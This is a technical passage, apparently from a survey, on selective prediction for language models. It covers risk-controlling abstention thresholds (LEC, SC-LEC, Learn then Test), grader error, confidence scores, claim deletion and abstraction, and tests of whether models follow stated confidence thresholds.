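Selective risk stays within the 20% ceiling at coverages up to 12.5% and again between 50% and 62.5%. With 25 fitting examples, LEC abstains on every input in 54% of fitting sets. In the rest, it sometimes chooses a coverage where the risk exceeds 20%. Wang and colleagues enumerated all 3,276 ways 25 examples can fall into the four groups and calculated an exact average selective risk of 20.8%.

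The proof wrongly treats the fitting examples and the new question as interchangeable after the rule has chosen a threshold. They differ by then because only an error in the fitting set can stop the rule from choosing a threshold that would accept it.

The 0.8-point excess comes from an artificial example with very few labels, so it doesn't justify expecting large failures in general, but a literal reading of the published formula gives 25.0% on the same example. On real questions, LEC's measured error exceeded the target in 21 of 60 combinations of question set, model and target. Most of the excesses were small and could have been chance. The largest was on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, where a 5% target led to 7.3% error at only 2.6% coverage.

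### A safe anchor and a limited search

The repair that Wang and colleagues propose, SC-LEC, starts from a threshold that is already known to be safe and loosens it only as far as its safety margin allows. They call the starting threshold the anchor. Its margin, or reserve, is

η = coverage × (r* − selective risk).

An anchor with 60% coverage and 5% risk has a reserve of 0.09 under a 20% risk target. An anchor with 5% coverage and no errors has a reserve of only 0.01, because it answers too few questions to offset many errors elsewhere.

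The tester picks candidate anchors on one part of the data and certifies a lower limit for their reserves on another, dividing δ among the candidates. On a third part, the final fitting set of n examples, the system may look at up to h answers beyond the anchor and take the loosest threshold in that range whose observed risk is within the target. In the version called SC-D, the range has to satisfy

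(1 − r*) · h ≤ (n + 1) · η · (1 − q),

where q is an upper limit on the chance that the anchor itself fails on the final fitting set. The left side is the cost if every extra answer were wrong, and the right side is the reserve available to pay for it. With n = 2,738, r* = 20%, a certified reserve of 0.0806 and a negligible q, the search may go 275 answers past the anchor. A stricter version, SC-S, compares the chosen threshold with the one the rule would choose if the new question were also in the fitting set, following Angelopoulos's stability approach. It needs a reserve large enough to cover the difference.

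Wang and colleagues tested the repair on three question sets with four Qwen models, repeating each test on 100 random splits of the data. For a 20% target, the table shows coverage and, in brackets, the error rate among the answers. The last column shows results for Learn then Test with 20 candidate thresholds and the same total number of labels as SC-D.

| Questions and model | Anchor | SC-D | Learn then Test |
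|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 67.3% (5.4%) | 77.5% (7.8%) | 99.9% (16.0%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 37.2% (9.9%) | 39.0% (10.4%) | 57.7% (16.9%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% (12.2%) | 0.4% (12.2%) | 27.9% (15.6%) |

On CommonsenseQA, the larger model was wrong on only 16% of all questions, so it could have answered nearly all of them and stayed within the limit. SC-D withheld more than a fifth of the answers, with no benefit under this target. Much of that loss came from the choice of anchor. The main tests used the anchor with the largest certified reserve. Coverage rose to 99.97% with the loosest certified anchor.

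On TriviaQA, the main problem was the small reserve. For the larger model, the observed reserve averaged 0.039, and the allowance for chance reduced it to about 0.017. The search could then typically go only 45 answers beyond the anchor, compared with 279 on CommonsenseQA. The smaller model had a certified anchor in only 2 of the 100 repetitions, and SC-S was unavailable for all four models at this target. The scores ranked answers about as well on TriviaQA as on CommonsenseQA, so poor ranking alone doesn't explain the difference.

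Across all 60 combinations, Learn then Test had higher coverage than SC-D in 51 and lower coverage in six. In the other three, both abstained on everything. Learn then Test did equally well in these counts when it used only the final fitting set, which has less than half of the labels that SC-D used. Wang and colleagues conclude that their experiments don't establish a practical advantage over Learn then Test. SC-LEC closes the gap in LEC's theory, but so far it has withheld many answers to do so.

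### On average, or for the threshold in hand

LEC was designed to keep selective risk within r* on average over the fitting sets the tester might have drawn. Learn then Test and SGR are instead designed to keep it within r* for the single threshold the tester obtains, except in a share δ of fitting sets.

A guarantee on average risk does not imply a guarantee that holds with high probability over fitting sets, or vice versa. Suppose half of all fitting sets lead to a threshold with 2% risk and the other half to one with 8%, at the same coverage. The procedure meets a 5% target on average, but half of the testers deploy a system whose risk stays above 5%. A guarantee with δ = 5% would rule this out, because it allows at most 5% of fitting sets to lead to a threshold that exceeds the target. But it would still allow one fitting set in twenty to lead to a threshold with 60% risk. If the other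 nineteen gave 5%, the average risk at equal coverage would be 7.75%.

SC-LEC combines a high-probability guarantee with an average one. The certified reserve is correct with probability 1 − δ. If it is, selective risk is within the target on average over final fitting sets, but it may exceed the target at the threshold the tester deploys.

A confidence level of 95% also doesn't mean that 95% of certified systems are safe. Wang and colleagues describe a system that is wrong on 40% of questions regardless of its score, when the target risk is 20%. Certification with 20 examples almost always fails, and the system then abstains. About once in 27,000 attempts, the system happens to get all 20 examples right and passes. Whenever it answers, its risk is therefore 40%. Learn then Test has the same limitation, since every certificate is false if no threshold is safe. A firm that tests many poor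 systems and deploys the few that pass can therefore deploy mostly unsafe ones.

Both guarantees describe accepted answers as a group, which is why the earlier comparison with knowing that one knows fails. When SC-D loosened the threshold for Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, 23.4% of the added answers were wrong, compared with 5.4% of those the anchor had already accepted. The overall error was 7.8%, well below the 20% target. A user who received one of the added answers had less reason to believe it than the target suggests, and the certificate would not have shown this.

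### Choosing a method

For a single system that will run for some time under an error ceiling, Learn then Test with the exact binomial is the best default. The tester chooses perhaps 20 thresholds on separate data, runs the tests once and deploys the loosest threshold that passes. If earlier experience suggests one threshold, testing only that one halves the labels needed. Fixed-sequence testing works well when the risk falls fairly steadily as the threshold gets stricter, provided the first threshold accepts enough answers to pass.

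SGR is convenient when the tester has no list of candidate thresholds and wants to search the whole range of scores. If the stakes are high, checking the resulting threshold on fresh labels is sensible because SGR's proof has a gap.

A guarantee on average makes more sense when an operator refits the threshold often, such as every week or for each new customer, and cares about the total number of errors. SC-LEC offers this guarantee if a large share of the questions are easy enough to provide a reserve. LEC's own rule can still suggest a good candidate threshold, but the operator needs to test it on new labels before relying on it.

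If there are too few labels to certify the target risk, the tester can report the bound they do support. Five hundred accepted answers without an error support a claim of at most 0.6% risk at 95% confidence, and no method can certify 0.1% from them at that confidence. Drawing new samples until one passes doesn't help, because each attempt adds another chance of a false certificate, so δ has to be split among the attempts. The guarantee also assumes that future questions come from the same source as the labelled ones.

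## Applying a threshold to generated text

A classifier picks its answer from a fixed list of labels, so checking it takes one comparison. A language model can word the same correct answer in many ways, and a long reply may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Fitting a threshold therefore requires first deciding what counts as an error, which confidence score to use and how much of a doubtful reply to withhold.

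### What counts as an error

Exact match accepts an answer only if its wording is the same as the reference answer's. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a model correctly says that Tom Felton plays Draco Malfoy, but exact match marks the answer wrong because the reference answer has his name as Thomas Andrew Felton. Such labels overstate the error rate, so a threshold fitted to them makes the system abstain too often.

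Lee and colleagues count an answer as correct if it entails the reference, meaning that the reference must be true whenever the answer is. "The film came out on 25 December 2008" entails "The film came out in 2008", but not the other way round. Yet in another of their examples, they label an answer correct even though it gives only the year and the reference gives the full date. Their automatic score is one minus the probability that the answer contradicts the reference, so a vague answer can also score well if it is consistent with the reference.

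For database queries, a grader can run the generated query and compare its result with that of a reference query. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines two versions of this check. The usual one runs both queries on a single database, where queries with different meanings can return the same table by chance. A stricter one uses several databases designed to tell such queries apart. Two SQL experts judged the answers of two models without seeing the verdict of either check. They found errors in 15–18% of the answers that the stricter check had passed, and in only 36–37% of those it had failed. Defective reference queries explain some of this disagreement. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the benchmark's 508 questions have one.

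### How the grader limits what can be certified

Suppose a grader passes a share a of the wrong answers and fails a share b of the correct ones. If the true selective risk is R, the labels will show

observed risk = R(1 − a) + (1 − R)b.

If a grader passes half of all wrong answers and fails no correct ones, an observed risk of 5% means a true risk of 10%. A grader that fails a fraction b of correct answers has the opposite effect, so even a system that makes no errors has an observed risk of b.

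Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, graded claims with a language model that looks them up on Wikipedia. They tested this grader on 500 claims they had labelled by hand, 273 of them correct. It passed 90.5% of the correct claims, and 92.2% of the claims it passed were correct, so it passed about 9% of the incorrect claims (a) and rejected 9.5% of the correct ones (b). With this grader, a system with a true risk of 5% would appear to have a risk of 13.6%, and a flawless one would appear to have 9.5%. An evaluator using the raw labels could therefore almost never certify a 5% risk ceiling, even with more labels.

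A tester who knows a and b can correct for them:

R = (observed risk − b) / (1 − a − b).

But b is estimated from 273 claims, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. By a rough normal approximation, even a flawless system could not be shown at 95% confidence to meet a ceiling below about 3.6%, however many claims the grader checks. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 3,500 correct claims labelled by hand. The correction also assumes that the grader is equally reliable on accepted and withheld claims.

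### Scores for text

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability. There are five common ways to get a confidence score from such a model.

| Score | Calculation | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or average their logarithms | None, if the probabilities are available |
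| Agreement among samples | Draw more answers to the same question and find the share that agree | One generation per sample, plus comparisons |
| Semantic entropy | Group the samples by meaning and compute −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share | The same as for agreement |
| P(True) | Ask the model whether its answer is true, and divide the probability of "True" by that of "True" and "False" together | One short call |
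| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 | One call, which can cover many claims |

An answer's likelihood depends on its wording as well as its facts. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, so long answers score low unless the score averages the log probabilities of the tokens. Even when a model puts nearly all its probability on one actor, it may divide that probability between "Tom Felton" and "Thomas Felton". Comparing sampled answers by meaning avoids this split.

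Semantic entropy also uses the answers outside the largest group. If ten samples form groups of seven and three, the largest group has a share of 0.7 and the entropy is 0.61. If they form groups of seven, one, one and one, the share is still 0.7 but the entropy is 0.94. Lower entropy means higher confidence, so the system answers when entropy is below a threshold.

Goren and colleagues compared three of these scores on claims in biographies by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Stated confidence ranked the claims best, with an AUROC of 0.74, followed by average log-likelihood at 0.69. P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.35, which is worse than random ordering. They left out the scores that require repeated sampling, but Lee and colleagues tested one of these, agreement, on GPT-3.5-Turbo. It allowed 78% coverage, compared with 28% for likelihood. That model is long out of date, and the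 two studies used different questions and different sets of scores, so their results don't combine into a general ranking.

The grader can also bias such comparisons. Liu and colleagues tested four scores based on agreement among 50 generated queries, grouped by the results they returned. The same database check can both form these groups and label the answers. In all 16 combinations of score and model, the score looked better when the check that formed its groups also supplied the labels. On the two models whose answers experts judged, forming the groups with the stricter check improved AUROC by about nine points when that check also supplied the labels. When the experts supplied the labels, the gain was 7.0 points on one model and 1.5 on the other, and the smaller gain could have been chance.

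A tester should therefore compare candidate scores on their own questions, with labels that were not used to compute the scores. Wang and colleagues point out that even the best score needs one of the bounds from the previous section.

### One biography, three ways to withhold

Suppose a model writes a short biography of an invented scientist. It makes five claims, and the threshold is 0.90.

| Claim | Score | Correct? |
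|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 0.99 | Yes |
| She was Norwegian | 0.96 | Yes |
| She worked in Oslo | 0.93 | Yes |
| She studied at the University of Copenhagen | 0.70 | Yes |
| She was born on 3 March 1912 | 0.55 | No, on 8 May 1912 |

To accept or reject the whole biography, the system needs one score for all five claims. The lowest of the five scores is 0.55, their product is 0.34 and their average is 0.83, and the system abstains whichever it uses. Abstaining keeps one error from the reader but also withholds four correct claims.

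If the system withholds individual claims, it deletes the last two and keeps the first three. The only correct claim it deletes is the one about Copenhagen.

A system that withholds detail searches for less specific versions of the doubtful claims. Suppose "she studied in Denmark" scores 0.86 and "she studied in Scandinavia" 0.94, while "she was born in March 1912" scores 0.62 and "she was born in 1912" 0.91. The system uses the most specific version that passes the threshold, so the text says that she studied in Scandinavia and was born in 1912. All five statements are now true. But if she had been born in 1911, "she was born in 1912" would still be false, and deleting the claim would have been safer.

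### Withholding the whole answer

Lee and colleagues withhold whole answers, which suits short replies to factual questions. Their guarantee has the high-probability form described earlier, with r* = 25% and δ = 2%.

Their simplest version applies Geifman and El-Yaniv's method to answers that people have labelled for entailment. Because those labels are expensive, another version has an entailment classifier label a further 10,000 answers and allows for its mistakes. The true error rate equals

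share marked wrong − share correct but marked wrong + share wrong but marked correct.

Suppose the classifier marks 15% of answers as wrong. If 3% of all answers are correct but marked wrong, and 2% are wrong but marked correct, the true error rate is 15% − 3% + 2% = 14%. The method bounds each of these three shares and combines the bounds to bound the true error rate. It can set a threshold on likelihood, on agreement or on both, whichever works best.

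| Labels and score | GPT-3.5-Turbo: coverage (error) | Alpaca-7B: coverage (error) | Target certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, agreement | 53.3% (9.1%) | 25.6% (5.5%) | No |
| Entailment, likelihood | 28.3% (6.1%) | 15.8% (3.6%) | No |
| Entailment, agreement | 77.7% (17.9%) | 32.0% (7.0%) | Yes |
| Entailment, automatic choice | 73.3% (15.9%) | 31.7% (6.9%) | Yes |

The exact-match version failed certification because its labels counted correct rewordings as errors, although few of its answers were wrong. The automatic choice avoided the poor likelihood score but did slightly worse than agreement alone. If no threshold can meet the target, the method returns the lowest bound it can find, so the user has to check that bound against the target, as with SGR.

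Conformal abstention methods usually control generalized risk, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues describe one by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues that bounds the hallucination rate, using the similarity among a model's sampled answers as the score. They built a simple version for database queries. It generates 50 queries per question, groups those that return the same results, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence score. Conformal risk control then selects the threshold on half the questions, so that on average at most 10% of new questions get a wrong answer.

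The guarantee covers only the errors that the grader counts as errors. Liu and colleagues fitted the threshold with the usual single-database check and had the experts judge the answers. By the experts' judgment, one model answered 20.0% of questions wrongly and the other 17.2%. A larger fitting set would not have helped, because the same check would have mislabeled some of its answers too.

### One score from several conditions

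*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) also withholds whole answers, but its score comes from checks on parts of the question. The paper uses two benchmarks, SciFact and PubMedQA. The task in SciFact is to judge whether evidence supports a scientific claim, refutes it or is insufficient. PubMedQA contains yes, no or maybe questions about abstracts of medical papers.

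A language model first breaks the claim or question into conditions and marks at least one as critical. A separate entailment model then estimates how strongly each evidence sentence supports or contradicts each condition. If the evidence contradicts any critical condition, the answer is "refutes" or "no". "Supports" requires evidence for every critical condition, while "yes" requires evidence for only one. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction across the critical conditions.

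The table shows the error rate among the answers given. The figures at full coverage are one minus the reported accuracy.

| Model | PubMedQA at 100%, 90%, 80% coverage | SciFact at 100%, 90%, 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0%, 45.1%, 46.3% | 60.5%, 55.1%, 49.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5%, 54.2%, 56.0% | 60.5%, 56.1%, 50.6% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0%, 57.5%, 59.0% | 60.0%, 56.1%, 50.6% |
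| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.0%, 63.3%, 61.9% | 60.0%, 55.6%, 50.6% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5%, 65.1%, 66.3% | 59.5%, 54.9%, 50.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0%, 67.5%, 65.6% | 60.5%, 55.9%, 50.6% |

On SciFact, withholding a fifth of the answers lowers risk by about ten percentage points, though half of the remaining answers are still wrong. On PubMedQA, every model has a higher error rate at 80% coverage than when it answers everything. The PubMedQA figures at 80% and 90% coverage don't support Abdaljalil and colleagues' conclusion that abstention substantially reduces risk at moderate coverage on both benchmarks. Stricter thresholds may do better on PubMedQA, since the areas under the risk-coverage curves, between 0.39 and 0.46, are lower than the error rates at full coverage.

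The score may be part of the problem because it takes the largest gap, so strong evidence on one condition produces high confidence even if there is no evidence about the others. Splitting questions into conditions also seems to have hurt performance on PubMedQA. Without splitting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 35% to 55%, and its risk at 80% coverage fell from 65.6% to 47.2%. Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute the lower risk to earlier abstention, but abstention can't explain the higher accuracy when the system answers every question.

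### Deleting claims

For a long reply, a system can split the text into claims and delete those with low scores. Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal factuality does this and, according to Liu and colleagues, guarantees that the remaining text is factual with a chosen probability. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes the method as choosing the most specific claim in a back-off chain, a series of progressively weaker versions. The two descriptions are compatible because deleting claims from a text produces a weaker version of it.

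A guarantee that all the remaining text is correct is much stricter than a limit on the share of false claims. A reply with 50 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, is free of errors only about 61% of the time.

### Replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones

Goren and colleagues call their method selective abstraction. The version they test works claim by claim:

1. The model writes its reply as usual.
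2. It splits the reply into atomic claims, each stating one fact about one thing.
3. It gives each claim a confidence score. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a sequence of weaker versions, such as "born in Warsaw", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe", and scores those too. The system keeps the most specific version that passes, or deletes the claim if none does.
4. The model combines the selected statements into a readable text.

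Step 3 takes account of informativeness by choosing the most specific version that passes. Informativeness matters to Mandelkern and Dorst's speakers, but a plain threshold doesn't measure it. A speaker who is certain only of the year can also comply with a certainty norm by asserting just the year.

Coverage now has to measure information, because a vague claim is worth less than a precise one. Goren and colleagues count how many things of the same kind a claim could describe. If E is the number of people and E_c the number who fit claim c, the information in the claim is

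I(c) = 1 − ln E_c / ln E.

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. These counts give "born in London" an information value of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the weaker claim keeps about 70% of the information. Coverage is the information in the final text divided by that in the original. It is only a rough measure, because when an AI annotator with web access estimated the counts for 500 statements, half of the resulting values differed from the Wikidata ones by 0.05 or more.

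### Abstraction compared with deletion

Goren and colleagues tested five models on FactScore, where the task is to write biographies, and LongFact, where it is to write long answers on many subjects. The table gives the AURC (lower is better), first for deleting doubtful claims and then for replacing them.

| Model | FactScore: delete, replace | LongFact: delete, replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.116, 0.075 | 0.140, 0.125 |
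| gpt-oss-120b | 0.604, 0.446 | 0.364, 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.710, 0.590 | 0.324, 0.279 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.470, 0.403 | 0.158, 0.140 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.459, 0.411 | 0.303, 0.273 |

Selective abstraction, which replaces doubtful claims with weaker ones, beat deletion in all ten cases, by an average of 21% on FactScore and 13% on LongFact. With log-likelihood instead of stated confidence as the score, it beat deletion by 27%, but this was tested on only one model and one benchmark. Its advantage was only 7–8% on average over letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without a sequence of weaker versions. Most of the improvement over deletion therefore seems to come from keeping a weaker claim instead of removing it.

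Part of the advantage may come from how the test counts errors. Each statement counts equally towards risk, however little information it contains, so true statements that are nearly uninformative lower the error rate. At a threshold of 98 out of 100, gpt-oss-20b's biography of the film director George Cukor kept 18% of its information. One of the remaining statements was that he was an older adult at the end of his life. Even at this threshold, the grader found no support for 17% of the claims.

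The stated confidences were also far too high. In a separate test on ten biographies, a confidence threshold of 80 reduced the share of gpt-oss-120b's claims that were unsupported only from 81% to 64%.

### Fitting the threshold for selective abstraction

Goren and colleagues therefore fit the threshold to graded claims. For each claim in the fitting set, they find the lowest threshold at which the selected version is correct, which is zero if the original claim was correct. They sort these thresholds from lowest to highest. For n claims and a target risk r*, they take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − r*), rounded up. With 999 claims and a target of 10%, that is the 900th threshold.

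Weakening claims works because each weaker version follows from the one before it, so raising the threshold can't turn a true statement into a false one. The number of original claims that end up as false statements therefore never rises as the threshold increases. Conformal methods require this condition, which selective risk doesn't meet. In a manual check of 582 weakening steps, 96% were valid.

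But this calculation counts a deleted claim as a success. The guarantee is therefore another limit on generalized risk, and the share of false statements in the final text can exceed r*.

The calculation also treats all claims as exchangeable, although claims in one biography tend to be right or wrong together. In the tests, the fitting set held 30% of the prompts, or about 55 biographies with roughly 50 claims each. At a 10% target, the risk would typically vary between fitting sets by about 0.6 percentage points if all 2,750 claims were independent, and by about 4 points if each biography counted as only one independent example. Over 500 runs per benchmark, the average risk came close to the target, but Goren and colleagues report noticeable variation between runs.

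### Whether readers prefer the vaguer text

On the ten biographies, the extra steps increased the average time from 109 to 281 seconds for gpt-oss-120b and from 8.5 to 80 seconds for gpt-oss-20b.

To test whether the abstracted replies were more useful than the originals, Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 unlabelled pairs three times each. The majority verdict favoured the abstracted reply in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority verdict on 25.

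For GPT-5.2, the most accurate of the five models, the judge instead favoured the original reply in 12 of 20 pairs and the abstracted one in three. In many of the 12, both replies were about equally correct, and the abstracted one had lost detail without removing an error.

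## Asking a language model to apply the threshold itself

In all the methods so far, code outside the model compares a score with a threshold. A user could instead put the threshold in the prompt and leave the comparison to the language model. This would require no access to the model's probabilities and no fitting set. It would also be closer to the philosophers' norms, which govern what a speaker should assert rather than which of her assertions someone else should pass on.

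### Putting the scoring rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are test questions that include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. For t = 0.75, they tell the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and that an abstention counts as 75% correct. Another wording sets a 3-point penalty for an error. Both wordings give the same threshold, as derived earlier.

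Error penalties are common in human exams, but testers of language models have usually applied them only when scoring, so the model couldn't take them into account. This makes results hard to interpret. For example, with no scoring rule in the prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest, so o4-mini was better on accuracy alone. When told in the prompt that an abstention would count as an error, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%.

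Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty, so training a model to guess less can lower its leaderboard rank. If tests stated their scoring rules and confidence threshold t in the prompt, a model could guess when t is 0 and abstain more often when t is 0.9, without losing points for either.

### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

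In February 2026 they tried this on four frontier models with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Kalai and two of his three co-authors worked at OpenAI, which makes one of the four. They ran each model with and without a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers and gives the first one only if they agree. (At a penalty of 0, where abstaining never pays, it picks the better answer instead.)

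The table gives the average score per question, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) quotes the scores for L = 3 and L = 9.

| Model | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 1, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated, with check | L = 3, rule stated | L = 9, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
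| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule helped every model at a penalty of 1. With the check but not the rule, the models scored 0.52, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.14, so the check helped Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 more than stating the rule did, and helped the other two about as much. Adding the check to the stated rule improved the score at every penalty.

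All four models abstained more as t rose, though not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 without the check, each scored below zero, so a program that always printed "don't know" would have beaten them. The scores also show how often the models must have been wrong, since

score = coverage × (1 − (1 + L) × selective risk).

At a penalty of 9, a system breaks even at 10% selective risk. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of −1.50 implies a selective risk of at least 25%, and Claude Opus 4.5's score of −1.01 implies at least 20%.

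A model can get a negative score because it applies the threshold correctly but overestimates its chance of being right, or because it estimates that chance reasonably well but ignores the threshold. The total score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a different kind of test.

### What compliance requires

Moon calls a model compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct exceeds the threshold t. Compliance is beneficial only if abstention is an available reply, the model has a usable estimate of its probability of being correct, and it compares that estimate with the threshold.

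A tester can't observe the model's own probability directly but can check two consequences of compliance. If the model complies and stating a threshold doesn't change its probabilities, a higher threshold never raises coverage, and the model never answers a question at 0.9 that it declined at 0.5. A model that always answers passes both checks without complying, so passing them is necessary but not sufficient.

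### The reply format did more than the threshold

Moon tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. One prompt contained only the rule from the SimpleQA experiment. Another added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the share of 500 questions on which the models abstained. It includes some larger models that Moon tested for comparison.

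| Model | Rule only: t = 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 | With the added line: t = 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the twelve versions | 24%, 20%, 19% | 93%, 91%, 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80%, 70%, 68% | 97%, 97%, 98% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40%, 36%, 37% | 97%, 98%, 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19%, 17%, 19% | 63%, 66%, 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17%, 16%, 14% | 38%, 40%, 41% |

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the added line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered mean abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when there was no scoring rule.

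An abstention rate of 93% leaves little room for an increase, but Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room and their rates rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Without the line, mean abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose, when it should have risen. On an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for the released OLMo 3, the decisions across five thresholds could not have come from a model that had fixed beliefs and followed the stated threshold. Moon acknowledges that stating the threshold may change a model's beliefs and that noise may cause some of these inconsistencies.

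A flat abstention rate across thresholds doesn't by itself prove that a model failed to apply the threshold. If the released OLMo 3's confidence was below 50% on nearly every question, then declining 97% of questions at every threshold would be following the instruction. That confidence would have been far too low for some questions, however, since the model correctly answered 32% of the questions it had declined at t = 0.5 when the prompt forced it to answer.

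Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the number did. At t = 0.75, stating the rule as points lost gave 24% abstention, and two paraphrases gave 35% and 10%. A line inviting the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, gave 55%. So a high abstention rate under "answer only if you are certain" doesn't show that the remaining answers are certain, or even that the model used a stricter standard than it would have for "probably".

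### Giving the model its probability

Moon tested whether the models could use a threshold if they knew the probability that an answer was correct. Moon showed each model a question and its own earlier answer, and stated a chance, from 20% to 95%, that the answer was correct. Moon then gave the model the scoring rule and asked it whether to give the answer or abstain.

If the stated chance that an answer is correct is 70%, a model that follows the rule answers when the threshold t is 0.5 and abstains when t is 0.9. At 20% it should abstain under both thresholds, and at 95% it should answer under both. The test measures how much the probability of answering drops between the two thresholds in cases where the decision should change, then subtracts any drop in cases where it should stay the same. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The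 average score was 0.037.

The released OLMo 3 did better than most. The stated chance at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain rose from 55% when t was 0.5 to 68% when t was 0.9, an increase of 13 points instead of 40. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, although both had barely changed how often they abstained on real questions. Evidently, a model that can compare two numbers in a prompt won't necessarily make the same comparison when it has to supply one of them.

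The probe does not test that comparison alone, because two of the four model families gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated chance. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.18, which suggests that a concrete answer interferes with applying the rule.

### Evidence that confidence affects abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report more favourable results in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA with four options. They used the model's probability for its chosen option, after temperature scaling, as its confidence. Then they asked the same questions again with abstention as a fifth option.

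GPT-4o was about 12 points less likely to abstain when its earlier confidence was 10 points higher. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, although the prompt gave no numerical threshold.

GPT-4o still chose poorly which questions to answer. When it had to answer every question, it got 36.3% wrong. When it could abstain, it answered only 43.4% of the questions, and 30.9% of those answers were wrong. The confidence measured from outside had an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold on that confidence would leave only about 6% of answers wrong at the same coverage. The prompt may have contributed, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

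To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, in Gemma 3 27B. They took the average activations on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. Without any change, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. At the strongest settings, adding the difference cut abstention to 7.0% and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

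This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is less clear that this something is confidence in the answer. The 50 questions were chosen by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option, so the difference in activations may include a tendency to pick or avoid option five. The paper attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between abstention and the real answers, but such a shift is hard to separate from the decision to abstain. The extra abstentions also reduced selective risk only modestly, from 46.3% when Gemma answered 93% of the questions to 40.8% when it answered a third.

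In the last part of the study, the prompt told the model to estimate its chance of being right silently, then to answer only if that chance was above T%. T ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. All the models abstained more as T rose, and GPT-4o's answers became more accurate. In the fitted model of its behaviour, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

A compliant model with accurate confidence would have a multiplier of 1 and a constant of 0. By this formula, GPT-4o behaved as if the threshold were 82% when told to answer only when its confidence was above 50%, and almost 99% when told to answer only above 80%. The multiplier was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. To get a particular threshold from such a model, a user would first have to measure this distortion on labelled questions.

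### Announcing payoffs and principles

A prompt can also include reasons to abstain. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that combines a request for a confidence level with the answer, a statement of the model's reward for each outcome, and a list of principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. They cite Williamson's knowledge norm as a motive for the principles, so the prompt is a direct attempt to give a model a norm of assertion in words.

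Their main version gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being correct, answering scores 2p − 1 on average, which is better than saying "I don't know" when p is above 0.7. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Average payoff |
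|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53.3% | −0.05 |
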